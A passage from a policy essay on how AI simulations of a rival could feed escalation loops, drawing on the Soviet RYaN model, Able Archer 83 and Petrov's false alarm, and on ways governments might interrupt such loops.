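| 70 | A desirable margin of safety |
| 60 | Safe from an American first strike |
| 45 | The score calculated by 1984 |
| Below 40 | Dangerously inferior to the United States |

If the score fell below 40, the KGB and the military would tell political leaders that they could no longer guarantee the country's security. By one account, the Soviet Union would then launch a pre-emptive attack within a few weeks.

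About 200 KGB employees entered data, and the Politburo, the Soviet Union's top political body, reportedly received monthly results. The board suspected that a computer model appealed to Soviet leaders because almost all had trained as engineers. But it found no evidence that they had based contingency plans on the scores, and the model apparently had no link to military operational plans. According to a more alarming study in the CIA's files, Soviet leaders wanted RYaN's data less to retaliate than to get enough warning to strike new American missile sites first.

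The score measured capability but not intent. KGB analysts assumed that the United States might launch a surprise attack if it ever became decisively superior. Yet the United States had been the only nuclear power until 1949 and hadn't attacked the Soviet Union. A low score couldn't show whether American leaders were planning an attack or had never considered one.

### How the search for warnings fed itself

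Soviet intelligence officers abroad also looked for signs of an attack, such as unusually full car parks at government offices, blood drives, the mass slaughter of livestock and officials suddenly leaving dinners. From February 1983, KGB stations in NATO countries had to report every two weeks, even if they had found nothing new.

Officers working on the requirement in London didn't believe an attack was imminent, but they sent Moscow what they could find. They forwarded a story about a local campaign for blood donors, and Moscow praised it as especially interesting. They also sent a British newspaper's report about a cruise missile exercise as a top-priority cable "of strategic importance". Reports usually reached Moscow without their sources or any context. The board described a "self-reinforcing cycle" in which leaders' fears led to more reporting, which increased their fears.

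Long lists of warning signs make this kind of mistake easy. The list for RYaN eventually had 292 entries. If each had a 5 percent chance of appearing in an ordinary two-week period, about 15 would appear in each period on average. Moscow would have needed to know how many signs usually appeared when nobody was planning an attack. A language model could search every British newspaper for such signs within hours, so a government that made the same mistake today could have far more reports to worry about.

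RYaN shows how a leadership's demand for warnings can produce them, even when the people collecting the evidence are sceptical. But this cycle ran inside one government, with no American computer responding to the Soviet one, so it isn't an example of two systems driving each other towards war.

### Did Able Archer come close to war?

Some historians believe that RYaN helped bring the two sides close to nuclear war during Able Archer 83. The exercise tested new procedures for releasing nuclear weapons and, unlike earlier versions, simulated moving NATO's forces from normal readiness through each stage of alert. Soviet planners had long assumed that NATO would use an exercise as cover for a surprise attack.

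The President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board thought the Soviet response was unprecedented. The Soviet Union flew more than 36 intelligence missions, significantly more than in earlier versions of the exercise. Some forces had priority targets and stayed ready around the clock to act within ten minutes. The board found the depth of Soviet concern "difficult to gauge", and acknowledged that American intelligence had detected no large-scale preparations for war.

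In *The War Scare That Wasn't*, the historian Simon Miles argues that Soviet leaders never considered a pre-emptive strike. His evidence, from archives in former Warsaw Pact countries and interviews with Soviet officials, indicates that RYaN was still a research project in November 1983. A month before the exercise, Vladimir Kryuchkov, the head of KGB foreign intelligence, told East German colleagues that the "central and fundamental decisions" about RYaN had yet to come. Intelligence services were still arguing over which warning signs to include and didn't settle the list until 1986.

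Miles also shows how much the Warsaw Pact knew about Able Archer. East German officers knew the script beforehand. Rainer Rupp, an East German spy at NATO in Brussels, reported no sign that the alliance was preparing for war. Soviet officers listened to the network that NATO would use to release nuclear weapons, and believed they would recognise a real order. At its first meeting after the exercise, the Politburo discussed only domestic matters. Mikhail Gorbachev, who was a member, later said that the exercise had never come to the Politburo's attention.

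Miles writes that the Soviet alert ended on 9 November, the day the exercise moved to the use of nuclear weapons. Leaders who feared a hidden attack would surely have kept their forces ready for that phase. But the board describes a suspension of most flights that lasted until 10 November, so at least some precautions may have continued longer.

Much of the case for a near-war rests on the account of Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London who was secretly working for the British. He remembered an urgent telegram from Moscow about an alert at American bases, but nobody has found it in the archives. The sceptics' evidence is also incomplete, because the KGB's own archives remain largely closed and some of the Soviet officials gave their interviews more than 20 years later, when they may not have wanted to admit to panic. Still, a pre-emptive strike would have required the Politburo's involvement,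 and there is no sign that it discussed one, so it seems unlikely that Soviet leaders came close to ordering an attack.

If so, critics of AI simulations can't cite RYaN as a computer that nearly started a nuclear war. But Miles accepts that Soviet-bloc intelligence officers passed on unsubstantiated rumours. Moscow had better information to weigh against them in 1983, and a government without a spy like Rupp might have been less calm.

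### Misleading the other side's simulation

A government that knows its rival uses simulations can try to influence the results. Before a surprise attack, it might keep its launchers in their garages and continue trade talks. It might hold the same exercise every year until the rival's system classifies it as routine, then use the next one as cover. The Soviet Union used Warsaw Pact exercises as cover for moving troops into Czechoslovakia in 1968. A weaker government might instead send out launchers it doesn't intend to use, hoping that a frightening estimate will lead the other side to make a concession.

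Commercial language models could make such deception easier to rehearse. A rival that guessed which model the Americans were using might get access to it and build its own version of the simulation. It could then try different moves in thousands of trials, without moving any launchers, until the estimate fell. The results might not carry over to the American simulation, because the rival wouldn't have the secret documents used in it.

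Deception can also frighten a rival by accident. The board quotes the FBI's observation that American agencies had sometimes given double agents material that could suggest the United States was able and willing to attack first. The KGB was looking for that sort of evidence. Officials who plant false documents today may be even less able to predict how a rival's AI system will interpret them.

The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI, NC3, and Strategic Stability*, a set of imagined futures for a 2025 workshop, includes one in which deception and AI errors reinforce each other faster than people can intervene. Deception could do harm even if it unfolded more slowly, because fear of being deceived makes honest signals less believable.

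A peaceful rival's withdrawal reassures leaders less if they think a rival planning an attack might fake one to fool their simulation. Suppose leaders think there is a 50 percent chance that a rival will attack, and the rival then sends its launchers back to base. If a peaceful rival would do this 80 percent of the time, and one planning an attack only 10 percent of the time, the leaders should lower their estimate to 11 percent. Now suppose they learn that the rival knows their simulation tracks launchers, and they think a rival planning an attack would fake a withdrawal 60 percent of the time. The same withdrawal should then lower their estimate from 50 percent to only 43 percent.

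Leaders who treated every reassuring sign as a trick could not discover that they were wrong. A peaceful rival therefore needs signals that would make an attack harder. Driving the launchers back to base may not be enough if they can leave again in an hour. Removing their missiles while the other side watches would be more convincing, because reloading them would take time and might be visible.

### What interrupts the loop

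Delay gives leaders time to learn whether a prediction is wrong. Starfire predicted an 82 percent chance of attack within 96 hours. If that chance was spread evenly over the period and 48 hours passed without an attack, the estimate should fall to about 69 percent. The danger might instead be concentrated near the end of the period, in which case the estimate would fall more slowly at first.

Leaders can safely wait only if their forces would survive an attack, which is also why secure forces raise the F/S threshold for striking first. In the early 1980s, the Soviet Union had good reason to worry that its forces would not survive. The board reported that normally only 15 to 18 percent of Soviet missile submarines were on patrol or heading there, and that no Soviet long-range bombers were ready for immediate take-off. After a surprise attack, the Soviet Union could probably have delivered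 only about a quarter of the 6,100 warheads it needed to meet its wartime objectives. The Soviets also calculated that new American missiles in West Germany would cut Moscow's warning time to about eight minutes, although the missiles' actual range was too short to reach the city.

A government can protect forces that are vulnerable in peacetime only by moving or alerting them, which the rival may see as preparation to attack. Soviet commanders ordered many of their precautions during Able Archer in secret. The board thought they might have been preparing to strike first, or trying to prepare for retaliation without provoking the attack they feared. Secrecy can avoid alarming the rival, but a precaution may look worse if the rival discovers that it was hidden. Submarines already at sea avoid this problem because a government can leave them where they are.

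Before leaders choose a precaution, analysts can interrupt the loop by asking whether the rival would have made its latest move even if their own side had done nothing. The President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board also proposed that, on the most important questions, analysts give leaders several explanations instead of one conclusion, each with a rough probability and an assessment of the danger of wrongly rejecting it. In 1984, analysts might reasonably have thought that Soviet talk of war was most likely propaganda, but the board argued that wrongly rejecting the possibility of genuine fear carried a much greater risk.

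In the Taiwan crisis, this method would have given the admiral at least two explanations for China's mobilisation: that China was about to attack, or that it feared an American attack. Sending more aircraft might help in the first case but would be dangerous in the second. He could have looked for a step that made sense in both, such as moving personnel into shelters.

A few people thinking this way can matter a great deal. In September 1983, a Soviet warning system reported that the United States had launched five missiles. According to Messmer, the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, doubted that a real attack would start with so few and knew that the system was new. He judged it a false alarm, and Miles writes that the General Staff accepted his conclusion immediately. Officers who had spent months reading simulated American attacks might have been harder to convince that the alarm was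 false.

Leaders can also ask the rival what it is doing. Washington and Moscow set up a hotline in 1963, after their messages had travelled slowly during the Cuban missile crisis. But the rival may not answer. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. Even if the rival answers and says it is holding an exercise, a government planning an attack would say the same. A call is more useful if it leads to something the other side can check, such as a date when the launchers will return, or an agreement that both sides will stand down some forces at the same time.

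Governments can also reduce the risk of a misunderstanding before an exercise starts. For Able Archer, the National Security Council kept President Reagan, Vice President Bush and the Joint Chiefs of Staff out of the exercise to show that it was only a rehearsal. This wouldn't have changed the output of a Soviet computer that only counted aircraft, so the builders of a modern system would need to make sure it takes such gestures into account.

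### What governments could tell each other

Messmer proposes that all nuclear-armed states renew talks on strategic stability, including how they see AI's role in their military and nuclear systems. She thinks these talks could build confidence and eventually lead to agreements on how states use AI. She also suggests extending the promise that Joe Biden and Xi Jinping made in 2024 to other nuclear powers, or having leaders make separate statements if they can't agree on a joint one. The talks seem more relevant to the loop, because statements about launch decisions, like most existing pledges, wouldn't cover adversary simulations.

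In one future imagined by the Institute for Security and Technology, the United States and China lead almost all nuclear powers in a joint declaration, with measures to make their use of AI more transparent, but only after AI errors have nearly led to nuclear use. In another, governments deliberately limit AI in their nuclear systems, but some analysts worry that it has gradually come to be used to filter intelligence without anyone fully understanding the consequences. Like the UN resolution described earlier, such limits might not cover simulations run by intelligence agencies.

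Recent negotiations are discouraging. CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reported in November that opposition from large arms producers, including the United States and Russia, had weakened an agreement on autonomous weapons. The agreement left open whether future measures would be legally binding. A ban on adversary simulations would be even harder to negotiate because nobody could verify it. Inspectors who can count missile launchers have no way to establish that no analyst in Washington or Beijing has asked a language model about the other country's president.

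Governments could more realistically aim to tell each other that they use simulations and how they check the results before changing an alert level. In the CSIS games, players who didn't know the extent of the rival's AI attacked more aggressively once fighting had begun, which weakly suggests that disclosure could help. But governments would have an incentive to make their checks sound stricter than they are. They would also want to keep the signals their systems rely on secret, since a rival that knew them could fake them.

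Advance notice of exercises is easier to check, because the other side can see whether the exercise takes place as announced. India and Pakistan agreed in 1991 to notify each other of major exercises, and a system given those dates would be less likely to mistake an annual convoy for preparation to use nuclear weapons. An exercise could still be cover for an attack, but analysts who know which movements to expect can concentrate on the ones that don't fit. A government can also add its own exercises and alerts to its system's files without waiting for an agreement.
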